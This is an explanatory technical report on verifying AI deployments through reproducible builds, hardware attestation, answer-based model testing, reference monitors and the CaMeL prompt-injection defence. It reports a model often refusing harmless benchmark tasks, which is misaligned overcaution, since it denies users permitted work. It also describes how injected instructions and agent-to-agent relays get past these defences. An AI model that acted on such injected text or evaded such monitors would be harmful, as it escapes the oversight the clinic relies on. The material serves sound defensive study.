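|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require a signature or build record | No, a maintainer could sign | No, the record was valid | Yes, there was no record | No, the project was not yet using PyPI's scheme |
| Rebuild from the repository and compare | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wait three days before installing | No, discovery took five weeks | Yes | Yes | Yes |

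PyPI recommends the three-day wait, which it calls a dependency cooldown. The wait takes little effort, but it works only if somebody else finds the malware during those three days, and it also delays urgent repairs. Some update tools therefore skip the wait for security fixes.

### How many packages can outsiders rebuild?

Rebuilding would have exposed all four attacks in the table, provided that the rebuilt package normally matches the published one. For Python packages it usually doesn't. Dietrich and White ran two automatic rebuilding tools, Oracle's Macaron and Google's OSS Rebuild, on popular packages from PyPI:

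| Releases | Macaron | OSS Rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted | 10,449 | 10,449 |
| Rebuilt successfully | 7,106 | 5,908 |
| Identical to the published package | 1,092 | 1,131 |
| Equivalent once harmless differences are removed | 3,588 | 4,374 |

Only about one release in nine or ten was identical when rebuilt, so a mismatch is nearly useless as a sign of tampering. If one in every 1,000 rebuilt releases had been tampered with and 19 per cent of the others matched, as with OSS Rebuild, a reviewer would have to find the bad one among about 810 mismatches. If 98 per cent of the others matched, there would be about 21 mismatches.

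The last row of the table comes from a tool that Dietrich and White wrote to discard differences that do not affect what a package does, such as the recorded version of the build tool. It accepts three to four times as many packages, but relying on it also requires trusting that each rule for discarding a difference is right. People have reviewed the rules, but there is no machine-checked proof that they are sound.

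The low rates reflect missing information more than unpredictable builds. When Solarin and colleagues built each package twice with their own tools, the two results were identical for 93 to 100 per cent of packages, depending on the registry. Matching what the maintainers had published was much harder. For PyPI packages without build records, their system found the source and completed a build in 49.1 per cent of cases, and 64.6 per cent of those builds matched the published code, even ignoring differences in metadata. Overall, about 32 per cent of these PyPI packages matched, in a sample that already excluded packages with no link to a public repository.

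The most common cause of a mismatch was a different version of a build tool or dependency. One package, for example, had originally been built with version 3.2.3 of the tool Cython, but nothing in its source required that version, so the rebuild used 3.2.6, which generated different code. Others arose because the project's release workflow had edited the source or added files.

Build records fill less of this gap than one might expect. PyPI packages that had them did about 40 percentage points better, but mostly because the projects that publish records also build more carefully. Using the record itself added only 3.6 points, and records are sometimes misleading. The record for version 1.5.2 of freezegun, a testing package, listed the commit that had started the release rather than the later one that changed the version number, so Macaron, which used the record, built version 1.5.1.

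Much higher rates are possible where one organisation controls the builds. *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025) reports that 98.28 per cent of the Python packages in nixpkgs, a collection with centrally defined builds, were reproducible in April 2023. The rate had been 6.01 per cent in June 2020, so keeping it high takes continued maintenance.

No one seems to have published rebuild rates for PyTorch or vLLM, the main packages on the clinic's server. Both include compiled code. Dietrich and White excluded such code because neither of their tools can rebuild it, and Solarin and colleagues could match it far less often than pure Python. LiteLLM is easier to rebuild in principle, but the tools failed on some of its releases too. These rebuild checks do not apply to the model's weights, because retraining does not reproduce them.

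The clinic can avoid part of the problem by building its harness itself from the commit its reviewers read. People who had installed LiteLLM from its GitHub source were not affected by the malicious release. The clinic would then have to protect its own build machine, and would probably still download PyTorch in compiled form. It can check that file's hash and publisher, and should record that nobody has independently verified that the file was built from PyTorch's source code.

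### Fixes that are missing from the latest release

The published source and the installed program can also differ without any attacker. Maintainers usually fix a flaw on the main branch, the copy of the code where development continues, and then have to copy the fix into each release line they still support. If they forget, a reader of the main branch sees the fix, but anyone who installs the latest release still gets the flaw.

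In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, Bressers (2026) interviews Nisimi, a researcher at Orca Security who searches for these gaps. Nisimi says the maintainers generally knew they were fixing a vulnerability, and that the change often cites the security advisory's number, which makes the gap easy for attackers to find. Many projects copy the repair by hand. Some have a label that should trigger the copying automatically, but nobody applies the label, or the automation fails. Nisimi puts his findings in the thousands. That is his own count, and his employer sells security software, but the mechanism is simple enough for anyone to check a given project.

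The clinic's reviewers should therefore read the commit behind the release that the clinic installs, rather than the main branch. When an advisory appears, the clinic should check that release's code for the fix, since a higher version number does not guarantee that the fix is included.

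## Checking what a remote service is running

The clinic's harness and server run in a cloud provider's data centre, where the provider's staff could in principle replace the software, change its settings or read its memory. Customers of a commercial AI service have even less evidence of what is running, because they never install the software. In both cases, users can't confirm that the published code is what is running unless the machine provides proof of what it has loaded.

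Much of this proof comes from remote attestation, a statement signed by hardware about which software a distant machine has loaded. Remote attestation relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that isolates a running program from the machine's operator. According to *Double Blind Evals* (2026), the chip creates a new encryption key each time the environment starts, uses it to encrypt everything the program holds in memory, and destroys it when the environment stops. Cloud providers rent out confidential virtual machines, which protect a whole operating system this way.

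### One request from the clinic

Suppose the clinic rents a confidential virtual machine. Its contractor and the other hospital have each rebuilt the server software from source. They agree on the value a processor should report for it and have published that value in a public log.

When the machine starts, the processor hashes each piece of software as it loads and combines the hashes into one value, called the measurement. A common way to do this is to hash each new component together with the result so far:

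*M*ₖ = H(*M*ₖ₋₁, component *k*)

Here H is the hash function. Changing one byte of the operating system changes every later value of *M*. No attacker can feasibly choose a later component that restores the expected result.

A doctor then asks for a letter:

1. The doctor's computer contacts the server and sends it a random number.
2. The server asks the processor for a report. The report contains the measurement, the version of the processor's firmware, the random number, and a public key whose private half exists only inside the isolated environment.
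3. The processor signs the report with a key unique to that chip. A certificate from the manufacturer confirms that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
4. The doctor's computer checks the signature, the random number and the firmware version, and looks for the measurement in the log. If any check fails, it sends nothing.
5. The computer encrypts the patient's record so that only the holder of the private key can read it. The cloud provider's network carries the encrypted record to the server.
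6. The server decrypts the record, runs the model and sends back an encrypted draft.

Without the random number, an attacker could replay an old report. Without the public key, an attacker could forward a genuine machine's report and receive the patient's record on a different machine.

The log matters because a processor will sign an accurate report about any software, including a version that copies patients' records. If the doctor's computer accepted whatever measurement the operator called current, the operator could give this clinic a version that nobody else saw. With a transparency log, a version made for one customer has to appear where everyone can find it.

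Such logs usually arrange their entries in a tree. The log's operator hashes every entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until only one value remains, and signs that value. To show that a build is in a log of a million entries, the operator needs to supply only about 20 hashes, from which the doctor's computer can recompute the signed value. Changing an old entry would change that value. The operator could still show the clinic one log and everyone else another, so outsiders need to compare the signed values they receive.

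### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

The best-known service of this kind is Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which Apple introduced in 2024 for requests too demanding for the model on an iPhone, iPad or Mac. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes servers that use the company's own chips and run a reduced version of its iPhone and Mac operating systems. The user's device encrypts each request so that only servers whose measurements match the public log can read it.

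Apple also limits what a logged server can do. The servers have no remote shell through which an administrator could type commands, and only predefined types of log entries can leave them. Each restart creates new encryption keys for the server's storage, which makes anything left there unreadable. An outside company relays the requests and hides the sender's network address, so an attacker who controls one server can't direct a particular person's requests to it.

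Apple publishes a log of the measurements of all code that runs on the servers, along with the compiled software for every production build. The software may appear up to 90 days after its log entry. During that time, devices may send data to a version that outsiders can identify but not yet examine, although Apple can't later deny having used it.

Researchers can also run the server software themselves. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes a virtual research environment that works on a Mac with an Apple chip and at least 16 gigabytes of memory. The environment runs a real release of the server software, with small changes to the kernel and the startup process. Researchers can modify the software, watch it run and send requests to demonstration models. Apple pays up to $1 million for the most serious remote attack on Private Cloud Compute, and up to $100,000 for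 a way to run unattested code.

Apple keeps much of the source code for Private Cloud Compute closed. It has released selected parts, including the code that creates and checks attestations and the filter that controls what servers may log, but its licence allows only limited use, so even these parts are not open source. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers cannot rebuild the compiled programs from source, and that the programs lack the function names that would make them easier to read. Anyone can confirm that a server runs a particular published program, but they have to work out what the program does largely from compiled code.

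Dittmar and colleagues examined the software on Apple's devices and tested how the live service responded to altered access tokens. A device gets a long-term token showing that it may use PCC, and exchanges it for batches of one-time tokens that it spends on requests. The researchers confirmed that the devices used the PCC protocol, but found several departures from the documentation:

- The service accepted some "one-time" tokens between two and five times.
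- It accepted one-time tokens from one Mac together with the long-term token from another, although Apple's documentation says it checks that they belong together.
- It accepted long-term tokens with an erased signature, although the published source code contains a check for this.

None of these faults let the researchers read anyone's requests, and an attacker would still need a valid one-time token. The missing signature check is the most relevant here, because someone who had read only the source would have believed the service performed it. The researchers say Apple acknowledged their reports and clarified its documentation but did not change the protocol or the checks.

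In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres for its most demanding tasks. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that these servers use Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Attestation has to rely on at least two independent manufacturers for any component that could leak user data if compromised. Apple also keeps a cryptographically verifiable, append-only record of the hardware. Not all the protections were active at the announcement, and Apple planned to add the rest over the summer. Google Cloud describes the software that runs the host machines as open source.

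### Meta's Private Processing

Meta built Private Processing so that WhatsApp could offer AI features, such as summaries of unread messages, without letting Meta read the messages. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes the system, which uses AMD processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs. As with Apple's service, the user's phone checks the attestation before it sends anything. A separate company, Cloudflare, holds the log, which makes it harder for Meta to rewrite the log or show different versions to different users. The log covers model weights as well as programs.

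Meta commissioned two outside reviews. According to heise online's *Writing Help*, the security company NCC Group found 21 issues and Trail of Bits found 28. NCC Group mainly read the source code, and its review included the attestation, the GPU settings and the instructions given to the models. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 12 weeks of work and rates eight of the 28 issues as highly severe.

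In Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), four of the flaws correspond closely to steps in the clinic's request. In each case the attestation could pass although the system was unsafe:

| Flaw | What an attacker could do | Meta's repair |
|---|---|---|
| The server loaded some settings after the processor had taken the measurement | Use a setting to load malicious code | Reject dangerous settings and allow only safe characters |
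| The measurement omitted tables that describe the hardware to the operating system | Invent a device with access to protected memory | Check the tables during startup, so that tampering changes the measurement |
| The phone trusted the firmware version stated in the report | Run old firmware with known flaws and claim that it was new | Check the version against AMD's signed certificate |
| The report contained no fresh random number | Steal one report and its keys, then use them on a fake server indefinitely | Tie each report to a single connection |

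The flaw involving settings was particularly easy to overlook. Even if the measured program matched the one in the log, someone at Meta could have used an ordinary operating-system setting to make it load another file at startup. Anyone who attests a service therefore has to measure everything it loads, or check each unmeasured input as carefully as if an attacker had written it.

Before launch, Meta fixed 16 of the 28 issues and partly fixed four. It left the other eight, all of low or informational severity, unfixed and gave a reason for each. Trail of Bits regards the flaws as implementation mistakes rather than a failure of the basic idea, but expects other services to make similar mistakes. It also says that outsiders must be able to reproduce the server images to verify the system, and that Meta has made progress but has found full reproducibility difficult.

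### Google's Private AI Compute and a more open design

Google's Private AI Compute uses attestation differently, in that Google's own systems check a server's attestation and the user's phone doesn't. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025), a review by NCC Group, explains that the phone trusts a public key built into its software. One of Google's internal systems holds the matching private key and decrypts data for a server only if another, Borg Prime, has checked that server's attestation. The user therefore relies on Google's checks for confidence in the server.

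As of November 2025, Google was publishing hashes of the server programs but not the programs themselves. An outsider could therefore tell that a program had changed but could not examine either version. Google said that future releases would let experts inspect the attestation evidence and give them more access to code and compiled programs.

Ten NCC Group consultants spent 100 person-days on the review. They found that, under particular conditions, an attacker might use the timing of messages to identify users despite the relay that hides their addresses. Google replied that traffic from many users makes this difficult. The review did not cover the underlying AMD security platform. The reviewers mainly concluded that the design gives strong protection against a rogue administrator, but that Google as an organisation could still expose user data, for instance by authorising an altered server.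 They considered this power unavoidable because Google builds both the chips and the service.

A separate Google system makes much more of its software open source. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes a way to compute statistics from data on many people's devices. Each device checks that the program managing the decryption keys appears in a public log, and that the log contains the access policy, which specifies which programs may process the data and how they are configured. Outsiders can rebuild both the key-management and data-processing software from open-source code and compare the results with the log.

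| Service | Who checks the attestation | What outsiders can examine | Can they rebuild it from source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple PCC | User's device | Log, compiled programs and some source | No |
| Meta Private Processing | User's device | Log held by Cloudflare, and published reviews | Not fully |
| Google Private AI Compute, November 2025 | Google's own systems | Hashes and a published review | No |
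| Google's analytics design | User's device | Log, policies and source | Yes |

The analytics design is the closest to what the clinic wants, but it produces statistics about groups of people rather than answers to individual requests. It still exposes some information, including the length of encrypted messages and the timing of the work. The clinic could use an open-source server to build something similar for its letters, but it would have to extend the checks to its GPUs and would probably still depend on NVIDIA's closed libraries.

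### Trust in the chip maker

Every attestation depends on the manufacturer's key and on the firmware that takes or signs the measurement. If the manufacturer signs a certificate for a false key, or its firmware reports the wrong measurement, the doctor's computer will accept the result. Much of this firmware is closed-source, so the clinic can't check it the way it checks the server.

Cryptography could in theory remove this dependence by letting a machine compute on data that stays encrypted. Anderson and colleagues note that these methods can now handle a few simple tasks, such as producing a digital signature, but that modern AI inference takes millions to billions of times more computation. Apple's use of two independent manufacturers is a more practical defence, because an attacker would have to defeat both to forge the combined attestation. But *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain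 and Nguyen, 2026) points out that running PCC on Google Cloud also increases the number of companies and pieces of firmware that users have to trust.

### Physical attacks

Attestation is supposed to protect the clinic from its cloud provider, but the provider's staff can physically open the server and tap its memory chips. Memory encryption should ensure that they see only encrypted data. In 2025, several research teams showed that this protection can fail.

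One attack, Battering RAM, used a circuit board costing about $50, placed between the processor and the memory, to redirect the processor's memory accesses. Another, TEE.fail, used equipment costing less than $1,000 to record traffic to newer DDR5 memory. Because these processors encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way each time, the researchers were able to use repeated patterns to recover secret keys, including keys that Intel machines use in attestation. With such a key, an attacker can sign a convincing report for a computer that has no protection.

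Intel published a notice about TEE.fail on 28 October 2025. Both Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to prevent physical attacks of this kind. That position is reasonable for a chip maker that never promised such protection, but it leaves the clinic exposed to its own provider. To carry out the attack, the provider would need only a small budget, physical access and a willing employee.

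Meta acknowledges that the H100 GPU does not encrypt its memory or its high-speed links to other GPUs. Meta considers attacks on either difficult because the memory sits inside the chip package and nobody sells equipment that can read the links.

Operators can reduce the risk by controlling where the hardware comes from and who can touch it. Apple photographs the components of its own PCC servers in high resolution before sealing the servers, and inspects them again when they reach the data centre, with an outside observer monitoring the process. After the audit, Meta restricted which processors its system trusts and began publishing the identities of authorised machines. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes adding evidence that a confidential virtual machine runs in a known data centre. This would help against someone using a stolen key on a machine elsewhere, but less against an employee inside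 the data centre.

### An attested program can still misbehave

A measurement identifies a program but doesn't show whether it works correctly. A server with the vLLM fault that could copy one user's answer into another's would still pass attestation, because the fault was in the published software.

A client's checks can also miss deliberate misuse by approved software. Husain and Nguyen tested this with a small imitation of an Apple service that uses PCC to process photographs. They wrote two server programs and put both in the log of approved software. The first returned a processed photograph. The second returned the same photograph but also kept a gradient, a set of numbers used to adjust a model during training. Both programs passed all the client's checks, and their outputs were byte-for-byte identical for all 27 test photographs.

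The second program kept only about 48 kilobytes, enough to reconstruct its 64-by-64-pixel input almost perfectly. In the kind of network layer used, the gradient for each input is that input's value multiplied by a factor common to all the inputs. Anyone who can work out the factor can divide by it and recover the picture. A service could therefore delete every photograph, as promised, and still keep enough data to recreate them.

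Husain and Nguyen did not test Apple's servers and do not claim that Apple does this. Their experiment also assumes that whoever controls the log approved the second program. On the real service, researchers could search the published programs for code that keeps data. Attestation makes that search worthwhile because it connects what they find to the servers in use.

The clinic's software and model have the same limitation. If the measurement covers the weights and the server's settings, attestation can support the claim that the model answering is the one the clinic tested. But the hash will match even if that model has a backdoor.

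Dittmar and colleagues had to test Apple's model from outside to measure its performance. Apple offers no general interface for this, so they disabled security protections on a research Mac to send the model their own questions. They also collected access tokens from several devices, because each token allowed only about 1,000 requests a day. On a standard multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the model scored noticeably below Apple's published results when the prompt included five worked examples, but close to them when the model reasoned step by step.

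### Testing a service by its answers

Most AI services offer customers no attestation. Zingg and colleagues point out that users of a closed model can only study its answers, for example by repeating benchmarks or looking for patterns typical of a particular model. The same is true for anyone using an open-weight model on someone else's server, where the host may have quantized or replaced it.

Most services choose each token partly at random, so the same model can answer a question in many ways, and a single answer is weak evidence of which model produced it. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) therefore compares collections of answers. The tester gives the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, collects several answers to each prompt from both, and tests whether the two collections could plausibly have come from the same model.

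The test needs a measure of similarity between two texts, such as the share of positions at which they have the same character. Let *s*(A, A) be the average similarity between answers from the trusted copy, *s*(B, B) the average between answers from the service, and *s*(A, B) the average between one answer from each. The difference between the collections is then:

*D* = *s*(A, A) + *s*(B, B) − 2*s*(A, B)

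If both collections come from the same model, answers should be about as similar across the collections as within them, and *D* should be close to zero. If the average similarity is 0.60 within each collection and 0.50 across them, *D* is 0.20.

To find out whether 0.20 is large, the tester can mix the answers to each prompt, divide them at random into two new collections and calculate *D* again. If only 4 of 1,000 random divisions give a value of 0.20 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation. Testers commonly conclude that the models differ if fewer than 5 per cent of the divisions give a value at least as large as the original.

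*Model Equality Testing* tried several statistical tests for detecting altered versions of models, including quantized and watermarked ones. With an average of only 10 answers per prompt, the best test had a median detection rate of 77.4 per cent across the alterations. In summer 2024, it was applied to 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had released. At a 5 per cent threshold, chance alone would flag only one or two of the 31 if all were running the released weights.

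If a test finds a difference in a service's answers, the cause may only be a change of settings. Passing the test is also weak evidence that the service is running as expected. A routing error at Anthropic at first affected 0.8 per cent of requests to one model, so a test with 25 prompts and 10 answers to each would have included only about two affected answers.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) later applied the method to closed models by testing "shadow" services, unofficial resellers that claim to provide access to well-known models. It tested eight combinations of reseller and model across three resellers, using questions from four benchmarks. On questions from a mathematics competition and a difficult science test, one reseller's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" gave answers that differed statistically from those of the official models. A second method, which identifies models by characteristic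 patterns in their answers, gave broadly similar results.

When a model's weights are closed, the official service is the only source of trusted answers. The test can show that a reseller's service differs from OpenAI's, but checking whether OpenAI still serves the same model as last month requires answers saved at that time. Open weights avoid this problem because anyone with suitable hardware can run a reference copy and keep it unchanged.

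If the clinic moved its assistant to a hosted service, it could repeat the test every week with its own reference copy. It would have to use the same settings for the service and the reference copy. It would also have to keep the prompts private, since a dishonest host that recognised them could send only those requests to the real model. Invented patient letters would make good test prompts because the host would struggle to tell them from the clinic's normal work.

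## What the surrounding software can guarantee when the model is opaque

A model produces text, and the text has no effect until ordinary code acts on it. If the clinic's model outputs a request to send a letter, the letter goes out only if a program sends it. The clinic's third claim, that patient data cannot be sent to unapproved addresses whatever the model outputs, therefore depends on that program and the machines around it.

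### The reference monitor

Operating systems have long had to run programs that might be hostile. In 1972 James Anderson (not Ross Anderson, who made the symmetry argument) described the reference monitor, a checkpoint between such a program and everything it could affect. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the reference monitor's three criteria to AI agents: no action can bypass the checkpoint, the program it controls cannot alter it, and people can verify it. In practice, people can verify the checkpoint only if it is small, or at least simple in structure.

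An agent harness suits this design because a model can only request actions. It is harder to ensure that every action goes through the checkpoint, which requires isolating the agent, as *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) points out. The clinic can limit its harness to a single network connection, to the monitor. It can also set up the target systems to reject all credentials except the checkpoint's, as *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes, so that an agent that reached the mail server directly still could not send anything.

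### The clinic's rule

Let *A* be the list of approved addresses and *d*(*x*) the destination of an outgoing message *x*. The rule is:

Release *x* only if *d*(*x*) ∈ *A*. Refuse everything else.

The model does not appear in the rule. Several other things have to work correctly, though:

| Part | What it has to do |
|---|---|
| Monitor | Read the destination exactly as the mail program will, and compare it with the list |
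| Operating system | Stop the harness and the inference server from changing the monitor or using its credentials |
| Network rules | Block every other way out, including lookups of internet names, which can carry data |
| Mail server | Accept messages only from the monitor |
| Program for editing the list | Let only authorised staff change it |

The processor and its firmware also have to work as documented. The first row is easy to get wrong, and vLLM's address filter failed there because of a backslash.

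The harness and the inference server are not on the list. If an attacker took over the server through a flaw in its code, the rule would still hold as long as the operating system and network kept the server confined. The clinic's reviewers can closely read a monitor of perhaps a few hundred lines, and the claim no longer depends on the far larger inference server being free of mistakes.

However, the rule is weaker than it looks. It would allow one patient's record to go to another patient, whose address is also on the list. A stricter rule uses a separate list *A*(*p*) for each patient *p*:

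Release *x* only if *d*(*x*) ∈ *A*(*p*) for every patient *p* whose data *x* may contain.

The monitor now has to determine whose data a letter may contain. Searching the letter for names won't work, because the model can paraphrase a record without naming anyone. The safe method is to track which records went into the model's input and assume that the output contains something from all of them. If the monitor also controls access to records and allows only one patient per session, it can identify whose data the letter may contain. But the stricter rule then depends on more code being correct, because the inference server has to keep sessions apart. The vLLM error that could copy one user's answer into another's would break the rule.

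### Checks that can be bypassed

Many agents have rules that resemble a reference monitor but do not meet all of its criteria. Li and colleagues say that an instruction in the prompt, such as "never send records outside the clinic", meets none of them because it works only if the model follows it. NVIDIA says that prompts, model safeguards and harness logic affect what an agent is likely to do but set no hard limit on what it can do.

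Li and colleagues took 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and looked for the counterpart of each in current agents. They found 11 with equivalent protection and 65 with no counterpart. They then ran experiments on Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. In these coding agents, access checks belong to individual tools, so if the file-editing tool refuses to change a file, the agent can still change it through the command line. Subordinate agents also inherit all the permissions of the agent that started them.

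NVIDIA acknowledges a similar limit in NOOA (NVIDIA Labs Object-Oriented Agents), the research framework it released when the Open Secure AI Alliance began. NOOA can run Python code a model has just written, but first it examines the code's structure and rejects certain modules. According to The Hacker News, NVIDIA states in its documentation that these checks are "not a containment boundary" and that such agents must run inside a container, a virtual machine or NVIDIA's own sandbox, OpenShell.

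A check on generated code has to recognise every program that could do harm, and there are endless ways to write one. The operating system only has to control a limited set of effects, such as opening a file or a connection, however the program was written. OpenShell applies such controls to what an agent can read, write, execute and reach over the network, though NVIDIA still describes it as an early preview.

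### CaMeL

A list of addresses is enough when the clinic knows all its correspondents in advance. A more flexible assistant has to handle requests such as "send a reply to the specialist who last wrote about this patient". It has to find the address in a letter from outside, and that letter could contain a sentence telling the assistant to do something else, an attack called prompt injection. The attack works because the doctor's request and the specialist's letter reach the model as one stream of tokens, and no known method makes a model reliably follow instructions in one part and ignore those in the other.

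In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and Google introduced CaMeL, a system for mitigating prompt injection. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it builds on his 2023 idea of dividing the work between two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and can call tools but never sees outside text, which is read by a quarantined model that has no tools.

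With CaMeL, the specialist's reply would go like this:

1. The privileged model sees the doctor's request and a description of the tools. It writes a short program: fetch the latest letter, extract the sender's address, draft a reply, and send the reply to that address.
2. An interpreter (ordinary code that carries out the program) fetches the letter and passes it to the quarantined model, which returns an address and a draft. The privileged model sees neither.
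3. The interpreter attaches a label to each value that records where it came from and who may read it. Because the address came from the letter, it inherits the letter's label as untrusted.
4. Before sending, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. If the address is not one that the clinic already trusts, it refuses or asks the doctor.

Separating the models gives control-flow integrity. The program exists before anyone opens the letter, so the letter can influence which of the planned branches the program takes but cannot add a step. If the program contains no instruction to delete a record, no letter can cause a deletion. The letter can still supply a false address, and the labels and policies protect against that only if somebody writes suitable policies.

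### How much work CaMeL still completes

AgentDojo, a common benchmark for such systems, has 97 ordinary tasks in office work, banking, messaging and travel, along with hidden instructions that try to divert the agent. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, adapted it so that one agent shares out each task among several specialised agents. They ran the ordinary tasks with no defence and then with CaMeL in every agent, with no policies set:

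| Model | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% |

Fable 5 often refused harmless tasks, perhaps because the benchmark looks like an attack, and this partly explains its low figures. Most failures under CaMeL came from writing the program too early, before a tool's result showed that another step was needed. An ordinary agent could then add it, but CaMeL can't. The stronger models lost less, presumably because they planned for more possibilities.

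Policy checks also reduce the number of tasks CaMeL completes. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL with GPT-5.2 three times on each of the 16 banking tasks. It completed 32 of the 48 runs with the checks off and 18 with them on. The exact rates are uncertain with so few tasks, but a second model also completed only 18 runs with the checks on. In a separate test on all 97 tasks, *SecureClaw* (2026) found that an adapted version of CaMeL completed 29 and that none of 629 attacks succeeded.

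Attack rates alone do not make a convincing case for accepting the loss of completed tasks under CaMeL. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, injected instructions succeeded against an undefended GPT-4.1 in 36.1 per cent of cases, but against an undefended GPT-5.5 in none of 949 cases. On that benchmark, CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's task completion rate by about 13 percentage points, with no successful attacks to prevent.

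But no successful attacks in 949 is still consistent with a true success rate of up to 0.4 per cent, and the result applies only to the attacks in the benchmark. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that a large public competition found successful attacks against every leading model it tested. A good test score cannot establish a claim that has to hold "whatever the model outputs". CaMeL's guarantee does not depend on which attacks somebody thought to try.

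### What later work found

The guarantee depends on the interpreter tracking every value correctly, and Garby and colleagues found cases where it doesn't. The interpreter updates labels only on the branch that the program takes, so a value that depends on a secret can end up labelled as public. Researchers have known about this kind of leak for decades. CaMeL also retries failed programs in a loop outside the part that tracks labels, and repeated retries can gradually reveal a secret. CaMeL's code is public, so anyone could look for such gaps, but Garby and colleagues describe them as subtle.

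Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the guarantee also fails when agents call one another. Each agent treats the agent above it as its user, so text that the first agent correctly handled as untrusted data can reach the next one as a trusted instruction, even though both agents run CaMeL without error. Attacks succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time on average. Their repair sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. It stopped all of these attacks, but GPT-5.5 then completed only 66 per cent of the ordinary tasks. The clinic would have to repeat its review whenever it connected two assistants, even if it had already approved each of them.

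*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, and kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models. An attacker could not add actions to the plan, but could still use misleading content on the screen to steer the agent into a harmful branch that the plan already contained.

Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents and wrote machine-checked proofs that its interpreter follows the labelling rules. With all checks on, an agent written in this language completed 36 of the 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2, about as many as CaMeL with its policies off. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. Both involved a task in which the user tells the agent to make whatever payment a file specifies, and the attacker has changed the file. Labels can't prevent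 this, because the user asked the agent to trust the file. The proofs assume that the developer labels each source of data correctly and puts a check in front of every sensitive action. The agent can mark untrusted data as trusted when it writes its plan, which lets it complete more tasks but weakens the protection.

A simpler rule may suit the clinic better. An agent permanently loses the tools that an injected instruction could misuse as soon as it first reads untrusted content. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, compares an agent under this rule with an imaginary one that has the same plan and monitor but a model that never obeys untrusted text. Dongol gives a machine-checked proof that anything the real agent leaks, the imaginary one would leak too. The proof relies on some assumptions about how injections work, for instance that each one causes a single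 tool call, and it doesn't rule out leaks that are part of the plan itself.

The clinic can avoid most of CaMeL's overhead because the steps for writing a letter hardly vary, so a programmer can write the plan once. The doctor chooses a patient and a recipient from lists, the code fetches the record, the model writes the text, and the code files a draft. Because no model chooses a step or an address, an injected sentence can affect only the wording of the letter.

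### seL4 and machine-checked proof

Even a small monitor depends on the operating system to protect it, and general-purpose operating systems are very large. The best-known small alternative is seL4, an open-source microkernel (a kernel that keeps only the most basic functions and leaves the rest to separate programs). *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) reports that it has about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code (direct instructions to the processor).

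The kernel's developers wrote a formal specification of what it should do and a mathematical proof that the C code does exactly that. The program Isabelle/HOL checks every step of the proof. Further proofs cover the isolation of programs from one another and, according to *It's Time* (2016), extend from the source code to the compiled binary. For the versions these proofs cover, users no longer have to trust the compiler, which removes the problem Thompson described.

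A proof changes what readers have to do. Instead of searching the C code for mistakes, they can run the checker, then concentrate on whether the specification says the right thing and whether the assumptions hold on their machine. *HYDRA* (2017) lists the assumptions behind the proof of the C code:

- The assembly code is correct.
- The hardware follows its specification, and nobody has tampered with it.
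- The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly.
- The code that starts the kernel is correct.
- Devices cannot write directly to memory, or are trustworthy if they can.
- Nobody can learn secrets by measuring how long operations take.

The assumption about devices is a problem for an AI server, because GPUs normally access memory directly. The clinic could put the monitor on a separate machine without a GPU and make that machine the AI server's only route to the outside. It could then support its claim about addresses without proving anything about the GPU drivers or the AI server's operating system. It would still need correct network and mail software on the monitor's machine, since the seL4 proofs cover only the kernel.

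Proof on this scale takes a lot of labor. *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (2015) reports that proving one property of 8,830 lines of C, that information flows between isolated programs only as permitted, took 27,756 lines of proof and about 51 person-months. The proof also relied on an earlier proof that the code was correct. At the same rate, one such proof for the 51 million lines of substrate that Cesarano and Monperrus counted would take about 25,000 person-years. Better tools may have reduced the labor since then, but for now it makes sense to prove properties of a small kernel or monitor and confine everything else.

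### Permitted letters and wrong settings

Suppose every part of the clinic's monitor works, but the model drafts a letter to the patient's own cardiologist that states ten times the correct dose of a drug. The address is on the list, so the monitor releases the letter. It would also release a letter that an injected sentence had made misleading. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains why separating instructions from data can't prevent this. Data that a model has to use in its answer will influence the answer, even if the model treats none of it as an instruction.

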